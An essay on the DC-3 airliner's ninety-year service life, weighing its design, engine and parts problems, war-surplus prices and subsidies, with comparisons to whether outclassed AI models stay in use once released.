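# Why the DC-3 stayed in service for ninety years, and whether old AI models will last in the same way

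## The DC-3, AI models and the decision to replace an old machine

The Douglas DC-3 is an American propeller airliner with two engines and seats for 21 to 32 passengers. It first flew on 17 December 1935. By 1946 it still worked as well as it ever had, but newer aircraft had clearly outclassed it. Airlines usually dispose of an aircraft some years after that happens, but they have been retiring DC-3s for eighty years, and a few operators still earn money with them in 2026.

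Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also release models that newer ones outclass. Like an old aircraft, an outclassed model still works, so somebody has to decide whether to keep it. The DC-3's long history shows how aircraft owners made that decision. It is unclear how far this history applies to AI, because the costs of keeping a model are very different from those of keeping an aircraft, and users often don't have their own copy of the model.

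### From sleeper to freighter

Douglas developed the DC-3 from its 1934 airliner, the DC-2, whose 66-inch-wide cabin was too narrow for two sleeping berths side by side. C. R. Smith, who ran American Airlines and wanted overnight flights across the United States, persuaded a reluctant Donald Douglas to build a wider aircraft by saying that American intended to buy twenty. The engineer Arthur Raymond and his team widened the cabin to 92 inches. The first version, the Douglas Sleeper Transport, had 14 to 16 berths. The version with 21 seats instead of berths was called the DC-3. American began flying the sleeper in June 1936 and the DC-3 in September, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

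In 1934, flying from New York to Los Angeles typically took 25 hours, with at least two changes of aircraft and as many as 15 stops, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the DC-3 Revolutionized Air Travel*. The same article describes a DC-3 flight in late 1938 that left Newark in the evening and reached Glendale, California, 18 hours 40 minutes later. Passengers could now cross the country in a single aircraft. Airlines also had a financial reason to buy the DC-3. Flight Safety Australia's *Tough old bird* credits its wider fuselage with a cost per seat-mile that no competitor could match. Boeing's *DC-3 Manufacturing* reports that Smith called it the first aircraft that could make money from passengers alone, without government subsidy.

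By 1939 the DC-3 dominated American air travel, though sources disagree about its share. Boeing applies the often-repeated figure of 90% to American passengers, and to the DC-2 and DC-3 together. The Centennial Commission and Flight Safety Australia apply it to the whole world and to the DC-3 alone. The Henry Ford's *1939 Douglas DC-3 Airplane*, a museum's account of one aircraft, gives three-quarters of American passengers in August 1939, which would still make the DC-3 dominant. If that lower figure is right, the worldwide 90% is very unlikely to be, since American airlines were the DC-3's best customers.

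The Second World War multiplied the number of DC-3s. The main military version, the C-47, first flew on 23 December 1941 and had a large cargo door and a strengthened floor. People now use the name DC-3 for the whole family, including the C-47. Douglas ended civil production early in 1943 and delivered 4,853 military aircraft in 1944. After the war the armed forces sold thousands of them cheaply, just as the big airlines were buying larger and faster types for their main routes, including Douglas's four-engined DC-4 and the Convair 240.

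Even big airlines that could afford better aircraft kept using the outclassed DC-3 for a dozen years or more. According to Delta Flight Museum's *Aircraft By Type*, Delta began flying freight in modified DC-3s and C-47s in 1946, refitted its passenger DC-3s with 25 seats in 1950, and withdrew the last one on 29 October 1960. Northwest ended its DC-3 service in late 1958, according to Northwest Airlines History Center's *Douglas DC-3*.

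The DC-3 found a second market in small towns. From 1944 the US government created and subsidised local service airlines to bring flights to them. Air Facts Journal's *Trans-Texas DC-3* counts thirteen such companies, many of them flying DC-3s in the 1950s. Pioneer Airlines of Dallas started in 1946 with six surplus DC-3s, according to Time's *The Perils of Pioneer*, and grew to thirteen, serving 21 cities in Texas and New Mexico. The Henry Ford describes a DC-3 that Eastern Airlines flew from 1939 to 1952 and then sold to a smaller regional airline. By its last landing, in May 1975, it had flown 84,875 hours, then a record for any aeroplane.

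The DC-3 remained a common regional airliner into the 1970s. After that, operators used it mainly for special work, such as hauling freight to rough airstrips, spraying crops, dropping parachutists and giving pleasure flights. Since the late 1980s, Basler Turbo Conversions of Oshkosh, Wisconsin, has rebuilt some DC-3s with turboprops (gas turbines that drive propellers) and sold them as BT-67s. One of these, a C-47 built in 1943, left Oshkosh in August 2025 for the Argentine company Mirgor, which wanted it for cargo and for summer flights to Antarctica. Flightradar24's *33 hours and 11,000 km* describes the delivery. Only one airline, Aerolíneas del Llano in Colombia, still flies the DC-3 in scheduled passenger service.

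### How many were built and how many still fly

Factories worldwide built 16,079 aircraft of the DC-3 family. Douglas built 607 for civil customers and 10,048 for the US military, Soviet plants built 4,937 under licence as the Lisunov Li-2, and the Japanese firms Showa and Nakajima built 487. Boeing gives different figures for Douglas's output, 455 civil and 10,174 military aircraft, but its total is only 26 below the 10,655 given here. The two counts probably differ mostly in how they classify the dozens of airliners that the military took over while they were still on the production line. The Centennial Commission also gives 10,655 for Douglas but counts only about 2,500 licensed aircraft, less than half the true number. Dron's *The immortal DC-3*, a survey that the Royal Aeronautical Society published in 2020, overcounts by adding the Soviet and Japanese aircraft to a figure of 16,000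 that already includes them.

The number still flying is harder to establish. Published estimates run from 2,000 in 2013 to about 300 in 2017 and about 150 in 2023. The first figure is not credible, and the fleet did not collapse within a decade as the three together would suggest. Smithsonian magazine reported "at least 400" in 2013, and a count for 1998 had already found only a little over 400 in commercial service. The photographer René Ligon has since tried to trace every airframe that exists in any condition, and his *Mapping the Survivors* puts the total at 657 on 22 August 2026. That includes museum exhibits, wrecks, aircraft under water and partial airframes, along with a few DC-2s and Li-2s. If 2,000 had been flying in 2013, more than 1,300 whole aircraft would have had to vanish in thirteen years. Ligon expects never to have a perfect list, but an omission of that size is hard to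 believe.

The trustworthy counts are those made aircraft by aircraft. Dron reports that Coert Munk, a Dutch enthusiast, and two helpers counted 172 in early 2020, about a third of them turboprop conversions. At about the same time, Flightradar24's *The future is bright for the DC-3* reported 184 recently active aircraft, based on the company's own tracking data. That number is only approximate. The article's national figures add up to 194, and the trackers miss many aircraft in remote parts of Colombia. In April 2026, a list of individual registrations kept by enthusiasts had at least 190 aircraft that had flown within the past five years and could still fly.

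The fleet probably numbers between 170 and 200, and it has not clearly shrunk since 2020. The estimate of 150 for 2023 is a little low. The estimate of 300 for 2017 looks too high, because it would mean that well over a hundred aircraft stopped flying in under three years. Flightradar24 describes a fleet that shrinks very slightly each year.

Even 190 aircraft are only 1.2% of those built, so the typical DC-3 has not shared the type's remarkable life. Some of the survivors are also largely new. Basler told Dron that it discards around 90% of the original aircraft when it converts a DC-3 into a BT-67, and American regulators require pilots to qualify on the BT-67 separately. Without the conversions, Munk's figure falls to some 115 aircraft. Munk knew of only one or two DC-3s in regular passenger service. More carried freight, and most did other work, such as research and pleasure flights.

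### When it pays to keep an old machine

An owner should keep a working but outclassed machine as long as its avoidable cost per year is less than the full yearly cost of a new one. The avoidable cost is whatever the owner would save by no longer running the old machine, such as fuel, crew and repairs. The full cost is the new machine's running costs plus its capital cost, which is the yearly cost of the money tied up in owning it.

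The original price of the old machine is irrelevant to the decision, since no choice made now can recover that money. Its resale value does matter, because the owner could sell it and use the money elsewhere. Pioneer Airlines eventually sold its DC-3s to the US Air Force for a profit of $945,537, according to Time. The airline went without that money for as long as it kept flying them.

To see how the rule works, suppose that an old aircraft would sell for $100,000 and costs $600 an hour to run, while a new one costs $5 million to buy and $400 an hour to run. Both carry the same load. If capital costs 10% a year, the money tied up in the aircraft costs the owner $10,000 a year for the old one and $500,000 for the new one. For *h* hours of flying a year, the old aircraft therefore costs 10,000 + 600*h* dollars and the new one 500,000 + 400*h*. The two are equal when 200*h* = 490,000, or at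 2,450 hours. Below that, the old aircraft is cheaper overall, even though it costs 50% more per hour to run.

| Hours flown in a year | Yearly cost of the old aircraft | Yearly cost of the new aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | $100,000 | $560,000 |
| 500 | $310,000 | $700,000 |
| 2,450 | $1,480,000 | $1,480,000 |
| 3,500 | $2,110,000 | $1,900,000 |

Low use favours the old machine because the capital cost of a new one is the same however much it flies. At 500 hours a year, the new aircraft's capital cost is $1,000 per hour, far more than the $200 per hour it saves in running costs. At 3,500 hours, the capital cost falls to about $143 per hour, which is less than the saving. The break-even number of hours a year is the difference in yearly capital cost divided by the saving per hour, so it rises if the replacement costs more to buy and falls if it costs less to run.

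The figures in the example are made up but plausible. *High Mileage*, an undated article in Air & Space magazine, prices a good DC-3 at around $150,000 and its direct operating costs at $600 to $700 an hour. According to Dron, Basler was asking about $10.3 million for a basic BT-67 in 2020, twice the price of the new machine in the example.

Actual hours of use fit the rule as well. The Henry Ford's aircraft averaged about 2,400 hours a year over nearly 36 years, which is typical of an aircraft that an airline depends on. The DC-3s still in use fly far less. Dron reports that the Dutch Dakota Association flies its aircraft for 120 to 150 hours a year on pleasure flights. Buffalo Airways, in northern Canada, mainly used its last DC-3 for two 45-minute freight flights a day, which add up to at most about 550 hours a year. Flight Safety Australia reports that an aircraft used for scenic flights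 from Melbourne flies only a few hours a month. At these rates, fuel savings could not repay the price of a new aircraft.

That does not prove that the rule explains their survival. The causation may run the other way, since an owner will fly an old aircraft less if it needs long inspections or its parts are scarce. The customers in Melbourne are also paying for the aircraft's age. Mike Falls, who is in charge of training at the company that runs it, told Flight Safety Australia that its commercial time was more or less over and that people booked out of affection. Those customers would not accept a cheaper modern aircraft as a substitute, so the comparison of costs does not apply.

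The example also leaves out upkeep that the owner must pay for however little the aircraft flies. Aces High, a British company that supplies aircraft for films, told Dron that it spent £100,000 a year just on maintaining its DC-3. If upkeep in the example were $100,000 a year higher for the old aircraft than for the new one, the break-even point would drop from 2,450 hours to 1,950. If it were $490,000 higher, the new aircraft would be cheaper at any level of use. Repair and the supply of parts can therefore be enough to decide whether an old machine is worth replacing, and so can the price of the replacement.

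### What it means to keep an AI model

The AI models discussed here are systems like those that answer questions in a chatbot or write computer code. A developer produces a model by training, a long computation that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A model version is one fixed set of weights that a developer released on one date under one name. The next version may have almost the same name but answer the same question differently, so a business that relies on one version cannot assume that the next will meet its needs. The frontier is the group of most capable models available at a given date.

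Customers can use a hosted model only through its provider's servers, and they never possess the weights. A provider deprecates a model when it announces that it will withdraw it, and retires the model when it stops serving it. After that, no customer can use the model, however cheap or suitable it was. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, keep and run. Its developer may stop supporting it but cannot recall the copies. Someone who has downloaded a model is therefore in much the same position as a small airline that has bought a DC-3 outright, while the user of a hosted model is closer to a passenger, who has no say in when the airline sells the aircraft.

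The replacement rule applies to models only in part. Weights do not corrode or crack, so a model loses value only through obsolescence, when something better appears. Its avoidable cost is mainly computing time. The capital cost, which almost entirely decided the aircraft example, largely disappears for the customer, because the developer has already paid for the training and a customer who moves to a newer hosted model buys nothing outright. The customer does face a switching cost, the one-off expense of testing a replacement and adapting to it. If that came to $20,000 (another invented figure) and the new model saved one cent on each request, the customer would need two million requests to recover it. A light user would never reach that number and would do better to keep the old model.

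An aircraft that flies 150 hours a year is cheap for its owner to keep, but low use gives the provider of a hosted model a reason to retire it. The provider must keep servers ready for the old model however few customers use it, and could be using the same machines for a newer one. A model with a handful of customers may therefore be the one its provider most wants to retire, and the provider makes the decision.

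A machine's service life lasts from its release until nobody runs it any more. Its economic life is the shorter period in which it earns a substantial part of its value. The DC-3 had an economic life of perhaps ten to fifteen years on the main routes, but its service life has passed ninety. An AI model might have a similar gap. Its economic life might be a matter of months, if models lose value as fast as some evidence suggests, but nobody can end its service life once the weights are on other people's computers.

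That gap matters because people may stop checking a machine during it. The Melbourne DC-3 has its own engineer, who inspects it before and after flights. In the early 2000s, more than half a century after Douglas built the aircraft, the Australian regulator made its operator find a fuller flight manual. People still check it even though it is outclassed and hardly flies. For AI models, we need to find out whether an outclassed model would stay in use and, if it did, whether anyone would still be watching it.

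## The case that the design kept the DC-3 flying

One explanation of the DC-3's long life is that Douglas designed a very good aircraft. Design affects the avoidable cost, since an efficient aircraft that is easy to repair costs less to keep. It also affects how long the airframe stays sound, and no owner can keep flying an aircraft whose wings have worn out. There is good evidence for both effects, except in the case of the engines.

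### The cost of a seat

The aviation writer Thomas (2021) puts the cost of running a DC-3 at 71.6 cents a mile in 1939 dollars, against 67.4 cents for the DC-2. Airlines usually compare aircraft by cost per seat-mile, which is the cost of flying one seat one mile. The DC-3, with 21 seats, cost 3.4 cents a seat-mile, and the DC-2, with 14, cost 4.8. The DC-3's seven extra seats added only 4.2 cents a mile, or 0.6 cents each.

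If every passenger had paid 5 cents a mile (an invented fare), an airline would have had to fill all 14 seats of a DC-2 to cover its costs, and would have made a profit of 2.6 cents per mile flown. At the same fare, it could have covered the cost of a DC-3 with 15 passengers, and a full load of 21 would have brought a profit of 33.4 cents per mile. C. R. Smith of American Airlines recalled that earlier aircraft had lost money at the fares airlines charged, even with every seat filled.

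Thomas does not give a source for the cost figures, but they are close to the 69 cents a mile that Donald Douglas estimated for his board in early 1936. Douglas also said that the Ford Tri-Motor, an older airliner, cost about the same to run and carried a third as much. That sounds like salesmanship, since Hansen, Kinney and colleagues (2007), in *The Wind and Beyond*, say the Ford carried 13 to 15 passengers. NASA's *Quest for Performance*, a history of aircraft design, gives no figures in cents but likewise attributes the DC-3's profitability to its 21 seats and its cruising speed of 185 mph.

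Cost per seat explains why airlines bought the DC-3 better than it explains why they kept it. Larger aircraft later cost less per seat on busy routes. But on a route with only fifteen passengers a day, the cost of the whole flight matters more than the cost per seat, so a small aircraft that is cheap per mile can keep its advantage.

The DC-3 was also lucky to arrive at the end of a period of very fast progress. One measure of that progress is the lift-to-drag ratio, the weight that an aircraft's wings hold up divided by the drag that its engines must overcome. Other things being equal, a higher ratio means less fuel for the same load. The DC-3 of 1935 reached 14.7, against 13.5 for the Boeing 247 of 1933. Hansen and colleagues name only two propeller aircraft that did better, and one of them, the Lockheed Super Constellation of the early 1950s, reached 16.0, only 9% higher. Later airliners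 were faster and larger, but their lift-to-drag ratios were little better. NASA describes the general layout of the DC-3 and its contemporaries as a kind of upper plateau for propeller aircraft. AI models released while the frontier is still moving quickly don't have this advantage.

### How the structure resists fatigue

The DC-3's wing goes back to the DC-1, the 1933 prototype from which Douglas developed the DC-2. In a conventional wing, beams called spars run from root to tip and carry most of the load. The engineer Jack Northrop replaced them with shear webs, upright sheets of metal that run along the span, according to Assembly's *Boeing's Innovative Aircraft Changed Aviation and Manufacturing History*. The webs and skin form closed cells, a construction that Air & Space Forces Magazine traces to Northrop's earlier company, Avion. Because the skin also carries load, the wing has many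 load paths, so if one part cracks, its neighbours can take over some of its load.

That matters because of metal fatigue, in which a part cracks after thousands of loads that are each too small to break it. *Fatigue Investigation of Full-Scale Transport Airplane Wings* reports tests of full-size wings by the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor. Cracks grew slowly until a critical percentage of the structure had failed, and then grew rapidly. That percentage was smaller under heavier loads. This result concerns transport wings in general, but it shows that a structure that fails gradually gives a mechanic time to find the crack, provided somebody looks for it.

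Douglas probably did not plan for the DC-3's resistance to fatigue. According to Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015), designers of metal airliners in the 1930s concentrated on static strength, the ability to bear a single heavy load, and gave little or no thought to fatigue. A wing with strength to spare is under less stress in ordinary flight, so the DC-3's resistance to fatigue may have been a by-product of its static strength.

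The DC-3's cabin was safer from fatigue because Douglas did not pressurise it. A pressurised fuselage stretches as the aircraft climbs and relaxes as it descends, so every flight adds to the fatigue. Two de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in 1954 after their pressure cabins cracked from this fatigue. A DC-3 avoids the problem by flying low, where the weather makes the ride rougher. Its wings still flex on every flight, and wing fatigue could be fatal in newer aircraft too. John W. Lincoln, writing on structural failures, lists a Martin 2-0-2 lost to wing fatigue in August 1948.

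The DC-3's wing did need attention. Its outer sections bolt to the centre section through metal strips called attach angles, which mechanics reinforce with extra layers called doublers. AirCorps Library's *Inspection of Outboard Wing Lower Attach Angle Doublers* (1944) is a technical order for the C-47 and its relatives, so this joint was already a concern less than three years after the C-47 first flew. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later issued a directive under which operators fitted heavier angles and doublers. The FAA's *Jig Fixtures; Replacement of Wing Attach Angles and Doublers* sets out how accurate the work has to be. The jig, a frame that holds the new parts in place, must have a perfectly flat face from the front of the wing to the back and be too rigid to be pulled out of line. A template fixes the position of every bolt hole. In Britain, Winkworth's *Fatigue behaviour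 under service and ground test conditions* (1964) compared fatigue in the wing of the Dakota, the British name for the C-47, in service and in ground tests.

The wing has therefore lasted partly because people strengthened it, which was practical because mechanics can unbolt the joint. The Henry Ford's aircraft reached 84,875 flying hours, and a freighter working in Ohio around 2000 had flown 40,000. The Melbourne DC-3 has flown only about 13,000 hours since 1945, so its survival is much weaker evidence of the design's strength.

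### Repairs and rough fields

Douglas engineers considered maintenance from the start. In a 1935 lecture, Donald Douglas said they had given great consideration to how long it would take to inspect the aircraft and replace parts. Thomas reports that fuel and electrical lines on the DC-2 plugged into the engine, so mechanics could change an engine in two hours. *A Designer-Manufacturer Viewpoint of Transport-Aircraft Needs* (1935) lists maintenance among the practical matters Douglas settled with the airline TWA while developing its transport.

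People who work with the DC-3 still praise its simple design. Bob Westbrook, who sold DC-3 parts in California, told Air & Space magazine that mechanics could reach the parts and replace them whole, as on an old car. Mike Falls of the Melbourne operator told Flight Safety Australia that the DC-3 is less complicated than the average twin-engine light aircraft. He said its systems do little but seldom fail. Time's *Jet-Propelled Gooney Birds*, written when the Basler conversion was new, gives 18 minutes of maintenance for each hour of flying, against 55 for the Fokker F-27, a newer turboprop. Time does not say who measured this or whether the 18 minutes include major overhauls, so the comparison is only suggestive.

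The DC-3 can also use airfields that faster aircraft cannot. An aircraft with a low stalling speed, the speed below which its wings no longer hold it up, can land slowly on a short runway. The DC-3 stalls at a little over 60 mph. By the start of the Second World War, according to Hansen and colleagues, virtually all advanced aircraft stalled at between 80 and 100 mph. Older aircraft had stalled at 40 to 50 mph because pilots needed to land on short, unpaved fields, and the DC-3's stalling speed was closer to that range than its successors' were.

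The DC-3 is not easy to land, however. The main wheels sit ahead of the centre of gravity, with a small wheel under the tail, and Hansen and colleagues explain that this arrangement is naturally unstable on the ground. Falls complains of heavy controls and low crosswind limits. When the wind at King Island, south of Melbourne, is too gusty, his pilots sometimes break off the landing and fly up to 24 passengers back home.

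### Freighters, gunships and turboprops

Northrop's wing also left no spar across the cabin floor, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes of the DC-1, so owners could fill the space with almost anything. In 1995, HistoryNet found DC-3s flying scheduled routes, carrying executives and hauling cargo that included fresh fish.

Air forces made larger changes. During the Vietnam War the US military turned C-47s into gunships. About forty years later, Colombia paid about $20 million to fit five C-47s with night-vision sensors, a heavy machine-gun and bombs, according to StrategyPage's *The Only World War II Aircraft Still In Service* (2012). South Africa refurbished ten C-47s in the early 1990s, five for maritime patrol, three for transport and two for electronic warfare. Other operators put DC-3s on skis for polar work.

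The most thorough conversion is Basler's BT-67. The company makes 32 major changes over about six months. It lengthens the fuselage by 40 inches, fits a stronger cross-member to support the wings, adds new wing tips and a modern cockpit, and replaces the piston engines with two 1,420-horsepower turboprops. When the conversion was new, Basler charged less than $3 million, while a modern small cargo jet or commuter aircraft cost $5 million to $8 million, according to Time. The price was about $5 million in 2012, according to StrategyPage, and Basler was asking $10.3 million by 2020, so buyers now need a reason other than a low price.

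The BT-67's advantage over the DC-3 in payload and speed depends on which figures are compared. StrategyPage gives the BT-67 a typical load of 4 tons, about twice what a DC-3 would normally haul. But the same article says a C-47 could carry up to 3.5 tons, and Air & Space magazine gives 3 tons for DC-3 freighters around the year 2000, which would put the gain between 14% and 33%. StrategyPage lists speeds of 380 km/h for the BT-67 and 240 km/h for the DC-3, but NASA's figure for the original aircraft is equivalent to 298 km/h, which makes that gain smaller too.

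Buyers of the BT-67 evidently think the DC-3's shape is worth keeping, which supports the case for the design. But Basler replaces the original engines, the part of the DC-3 that gives owners the most trouble, and that weakens the case.

### The freighters of Miami Valley Aviation

Around 2000, Miami Valley Aviation of Ohio was still using six DC-3s for urgent freight. One had left the factory in May 1944, flown passengers for Pioneer Airlines from 1946 to 1952, and then gone back to the Air Force. Its paint was peeling, and rain leaked through the windscreen onto the captain's left leg. Air & Space magazine reported that the plane was waiting to carry a load of car bumpers.

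The company kept the DC-3 because it carried an unusually large load for an ordinary hourly cost, which had also made it cheap in 1936. A good DC-3 cost $150,000, the same as a new four-seat Cessna trainer. Running it cost $600 to $700 an hour, slightly less than a Beechcraft King Air, a twin turboprop that could carry only a fraction of the load. The DC-3 was one of the cheapest ways to move up to three tons, especially over less than 500 miles.

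Don Elliott, the company's director of maintenance, said sentiment had nothing to do with it. The DC-3s still made money, he said, and "we still get over a thousand hours a year out of them." If he meant each aircraft, Miami Valley flew its DC-3s much more than today's operators do. If he meant all six together, each flew fewer than 170 hours a year. Either figure is well below the 2,450 hours at which a new aircraft became cheaper in the earlier example. By then the company also owned three business jets, and its chief pilot, Kevin Uppstrom, said the DC-3s had paid for everything it had.

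Uppstrom also warned new pilots to expect an in-flight engine shutdown every 500 hours on average. At 1,000 hours a year, each aircraft would have two. The FAA recommended an overhaul after 1,400 hours, but only half the engines ran that long without help. The main cause of failure was lack of oil, so crews used an electric pump to force oil through each engine before starting it. After a shutdown, pilots were tempted to push the other engine too hard, and that engine often failed on the next flight.

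These failures were expensive. Rebuilding an engine that had reached its 1,400 hours usually cost around $30,000, or about $21 for each hour it had run. Rebuilding one that had broken up started at $45,000. If that happened after 200 hours, the rebuild cost at least $225 for each hour run, for just one of the DC-3's two engines. Premature failures could raise the cost of flying a DC-3 to that of a light corporate jet. Air & Space magazine gives this as the main reason almost all passenger and sightseeing operators had abandoned the aircraft. Freight companies survived because they could generally charge more.

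The historian Henry Holden thought the engines were driving the aircraft out of service, because their cylinders no longer held pressure after several overhauls. Elliott was more worried about fuel. The engines needed leaded petrol, and he had heard that American regulators might ban it. For the original DC-3, then, the case for the design applies to the airframe but not to the engines.

### Parts and skills

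Even a sound airframe needs spare parts, and around 2000 there were plenty. Pat Keesler, who bought parts for Basler, could get good airframes with few flying hours for $90,000. He estimated that for every DC-3 still flying, another four lay derelict and could be stripped for parts. He joked that hoarders would have to wait 50 or 60 years for their stock to become valuable.

Westbrook's company, Standard Aircraft Parts, had bought Douglas's remaining DC-3 airframe parts and tooling, 33 truckloads in all, in the early 1990s. Boeing took over Douglas's parent company in 1997, ended its support for the DC-3 and sent operators to Westbrook. He tracked 150,000 parts on a card index and had about a hundred active customers. Another dealer, Tradewinds in Texas, had started with 22 aircraft and spares that Trans-Texas Airways sold off in the mid-1960s. Small airlines could therefore keep flying DC-3s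 long after the manufacturer had lost interest. But they were using up a limited stock, and Westbrook expected his to last at least ten more years, much less than Keesler's 50 or 60.

Keesler's pool of derelicts was either smaller than he thought or has since shrunk. René Ligon's 2026 list has 657 airframes in any condition. About 190 can fly, which leaves fewer than two and a half others for each flying one, and many of those are museum exhibits that nobody is likely to strip for parts.

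Prices have risen too. In 2021 Thomas put the price of a good DC-3 at $500,000, more than three times the price around 2000 and a rise well above inflation. In 2025 Falls told Flight Safety Australia that spares were still available but that their cost was "off the scale". Specialists in the United States now overhaul the Melbourne aircraft's engines, which costs much more than when local workshops did it. Falls's explanation is that a once common technology has become rare. He is one operator in Australia and cannot speak for the whole fleet, but that explanation would apply anywhere. The DC-3 was cheap to maintain for the several decades when owners could draw on parts and skills that earlier users had left behind.

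Even when parts were plentiful, Mike Hudon of Precision Engines, an overhaul company in Washington state, thought the declining number of people with DC-3 experience was a greater threat than any shortage of parts. The company held a symposium every other year, and the latest had drawn 120 people, most of them commercial operators. It also distributed a video of the damage that pilots cause, such as by closing the throttles so abruptly in a descent that the propellers drive the engines. Many DC-3 pilots were by then young people building up flying hours who had never handled this kind of engine. Such inexperience leads directly to the early failures that made the aircraft expensive.

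Falls now struggles to find qualified engineers, because the people who maintained DC-3s for the airlines are dying. A few younger engineers learn the work out of enthusiasm, although it pays badly. Keeping the few qualified pilots in practice is also a constant challenge, because the aircraft flies so little.

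## The case that cheap surplus and subsidy kept it flying

The spare parts and trained mechanics that made the DC-3 cheap to maintain came largely from the war, and so did most of the aircraft. Its long life may therefore owe more to circumstances than to design. The US government paid for more than 10,000 military DC-3s and then sold thousands of them for a fraction of their cost. The small American airlines that bought them also received a subsidy that gave them little reason to look for anything better. The surplus explains why the DC-3 spread so widely after 1945, and it still matters today. The subsidy mainly explains why the aircraft carried passengers between small American towns for so long.

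### How the government sold its transports

American domestic airlines had 371 transport aircraft when the country entered the war, according to the American Historical Association's *How Free Are the Skyways?* (1945), a discussion pamphlet for soldiers. Douglas delivered thirteen times as many military DC-3s in 1944 alone. The pamphlet put the world's likely demand for surplus twin-engined transports at between 280 and 1,975, less than a fifth of the number of military DC-3s that Douglas had built.

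Sales had barely begun by the end of February 1945. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which then sold surplus aircraft within the United States, had sold 119 of the 2,043 cargo and transport planes it had received, according to the Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945). The agency also held 13,709 combat planes and unflyable aircraft that it expected to sell only as scrap.

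After the war, a buyer could get a surplus DC-3 for about $25,000, when a new one had cost at least $60,000 in 1936. An airline usually also had to pay to convert a military transport before carrying passengers in it. In 1946 American manufacturers converted hundreds of wartime transports for airlines at home and abroad, according to the Aircraft Industries Association's *The Aircraft Year Book for 1947* (1947).

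The yearbook also includes an account of foreign sales by the State Department office that handled them. By January 1947 the office had sold or leased about 6,000 surplus planes abroad, including transports, trainers and light aircraft. It reported that hardly any airline in the world was operating without American surplus. The office was describing its own success, but it had certainly tried to reach every possible customer, using American diplomatic missions as sales agents. Officials hoped that airlines which started with American aircraft would later buy more. Friendly governments bought large batches, mostly of transports, for $30 million, about 20% of what the aircraft had cost. Britain, France, India, Italy, China and Australia also took over the stocks of spare parts on their territory.

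Many of the surplus transports overseas were too worn to be worth repairing after dropping troops or carrying supplies to China over the Himalayas. American airlines, meanwhile, were short of aircraft, so in September 1946 the government let buyers bring C-47s back into the United States without restriction, even those it had sold abroad.

Many of the American buyers were new to the business. Companies flying scheduled services between states needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal regulator, but nonscheduled companies did not. Time's *Aviation Death Sentence* reported that officials estimated more than 2,730 nonscheduled companies had been formed. It said the founders were usually veterans and needed only a little capital, some flying experience and one surplus plane to start. Some of the companies crashed their aircraft and others went bankrupt. California Air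 Charter lasted longer. It acquired surplus C-47s in 1946 and was flying military charters and contract services to Alaska in the 1950s, according to Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *California Air Charter*.

### How a used aircraft gets its price

The economist George Eads (1972), in *The Effect of Regulation on the Cost Performance and Growth Strategies*, describes how the market sets the price of a used airliner. Drawing on a 1961 study by Sobotka and Schnabel, he puts the price at roughly the present value of the aircraft's future net earnings. Net earnings are what the aircraft brings in each year minus what it costs to run. Present value is what those future sums are worth today, given that a buyer could have invested the money elsewhere. If an aircraft will earn *N* dollars a year for *n* years and other investments return a rate *r*, its price *P* should be about

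*P* = *N*/(1 + *r*) + *N*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *N*/(1 + *r*)ⁿ

Suppose two used aircraft carry the same load, each can bring in $200,000 a year for ten years, and other investments return 10%. The better one costs $150,000 a year to run and the outclassed one $180,000, so they earn $50,000 and $20,000 a year after running costs. By the formula, the better aircraft should sell for about $307,000 and the outclassed one for about $123,000. The $184,000 difference in price exactly offsets the extra $30,000 a year it costs to run the outclassed aircraft.

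The lower price more than compensates a buyer who flies less. A freight company might need an aircraft for only half as many hours and charge enough per hour to make that worthwhile. The outclassed aircraft would cost it $15,000 a year more to run but would still be $184,000 cheaper to buy. As prices fall, old aircraft therefore tend to move from owners who fly them constantly to owners who fly them less. The replacement rule still applies, with the old aircraft's price adjusting until somebody finds it worth buying.

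A low price cannot keep an aircraft in service if nobody can operate it at a profit. Time reported that the stunt flyer Paul Mantz bought 475 surplus bombers and fighters for $55,000, or about $116 each, although they had cost the government $117 million. The government also offered B-17 bombers for $13,750, about half the price of a surplus DC-3. Only ten of its more than 4,000 B-17s entered the civil market between 1946 and 1948, according to Aero Vintage. In Canada, most surplus aircraft could not get a civil licence, and only a few types were worth converting, according to an official account published by Statistics Canada.

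The First World War also left a glut of aircraft. The US government had about 12,250 aeroplanes in May 1919, and over the next four years it sold aircraft and equipment for about 13% of what they had cost. The Aircraft Industries Association blames this cheap competition for poor sales of new aircraft and slow development of commercial models. The association represented manufacturers, who had good reason to fear another glut, but American production did fall to 302 aeroplanes in 1921. Despite the surplus, no aircraft of 1918 stayed in service nearly as long as the DC-3.

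A low price alone was not enough, but the C-47 was also already an airliner. The war left more of them than there were profitable uses for, so the price fell to what the least profitable user would pay. People who could never have afforded a new DC-3 could buy a surplus C-47. The low prices also made it hard to sell new aircraft of similar size, including Douglas's own improved version, the Super DC-3.

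The bargain prices did not last. Pioneer Airlines made a profit of about $73,000 an aircraft when it sold its DC-3s to the Air Force, if it sold all thirteen. By 1960 a used DC-3 cost about $75,000, roughly twice the price just after the war, adjusted for inflation. If Eads is right about how the market sets prices, buyers in 1960 must have expected a DC-3 to earn good money. Cheap surplus explains how the first civilian owners got their aircraft, but not why later owners paid much more for much older ones.

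AI models have no equivalent of this market. Customers of a hosted model have no copy to resell. An open-weight model is free to download from release, so its price cannot fall later and bring in poorer users. The DC-3 won customers because it was much cheaper to buy than a new aircraft, but an old open-weight model has no such advantage because its successor is usually free too.

### A subsidy that rose with costs

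In July 1944 the Civil Aeronautics Board announced what it called an experiment in bringing flights to small towns. It knew that demand was weak. In September 1940, the 18 smallest towns with air service, all under 10,000 people, had each averaged only four arriving and departing passengers a day. The established airlines argued that they could serve such places by extending their routes. But the Board expected new companies to save more money by using small aircraft and offering plainer service, so it created the local service airlines.

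The first was Essair, later renamed Pioneer, which began flying between Houston and Amarillo in August 1945. It used the Lockheed Electra, a nine-passenger aircraft designed for short routes with few travellers. Within a year it had sold its Electras and bought 24-seat DC-3s, which cost considerably more to run. Pioneer had been turning passengers away at busy times, and on some routes it competed with large airlines that flew DC-3s. It asked for a bigger subsidy to pay for the change. The Board called the DC-3 "inherently uneconomical for local air service" but approved the increase, citing savings Pioneer expected to make.

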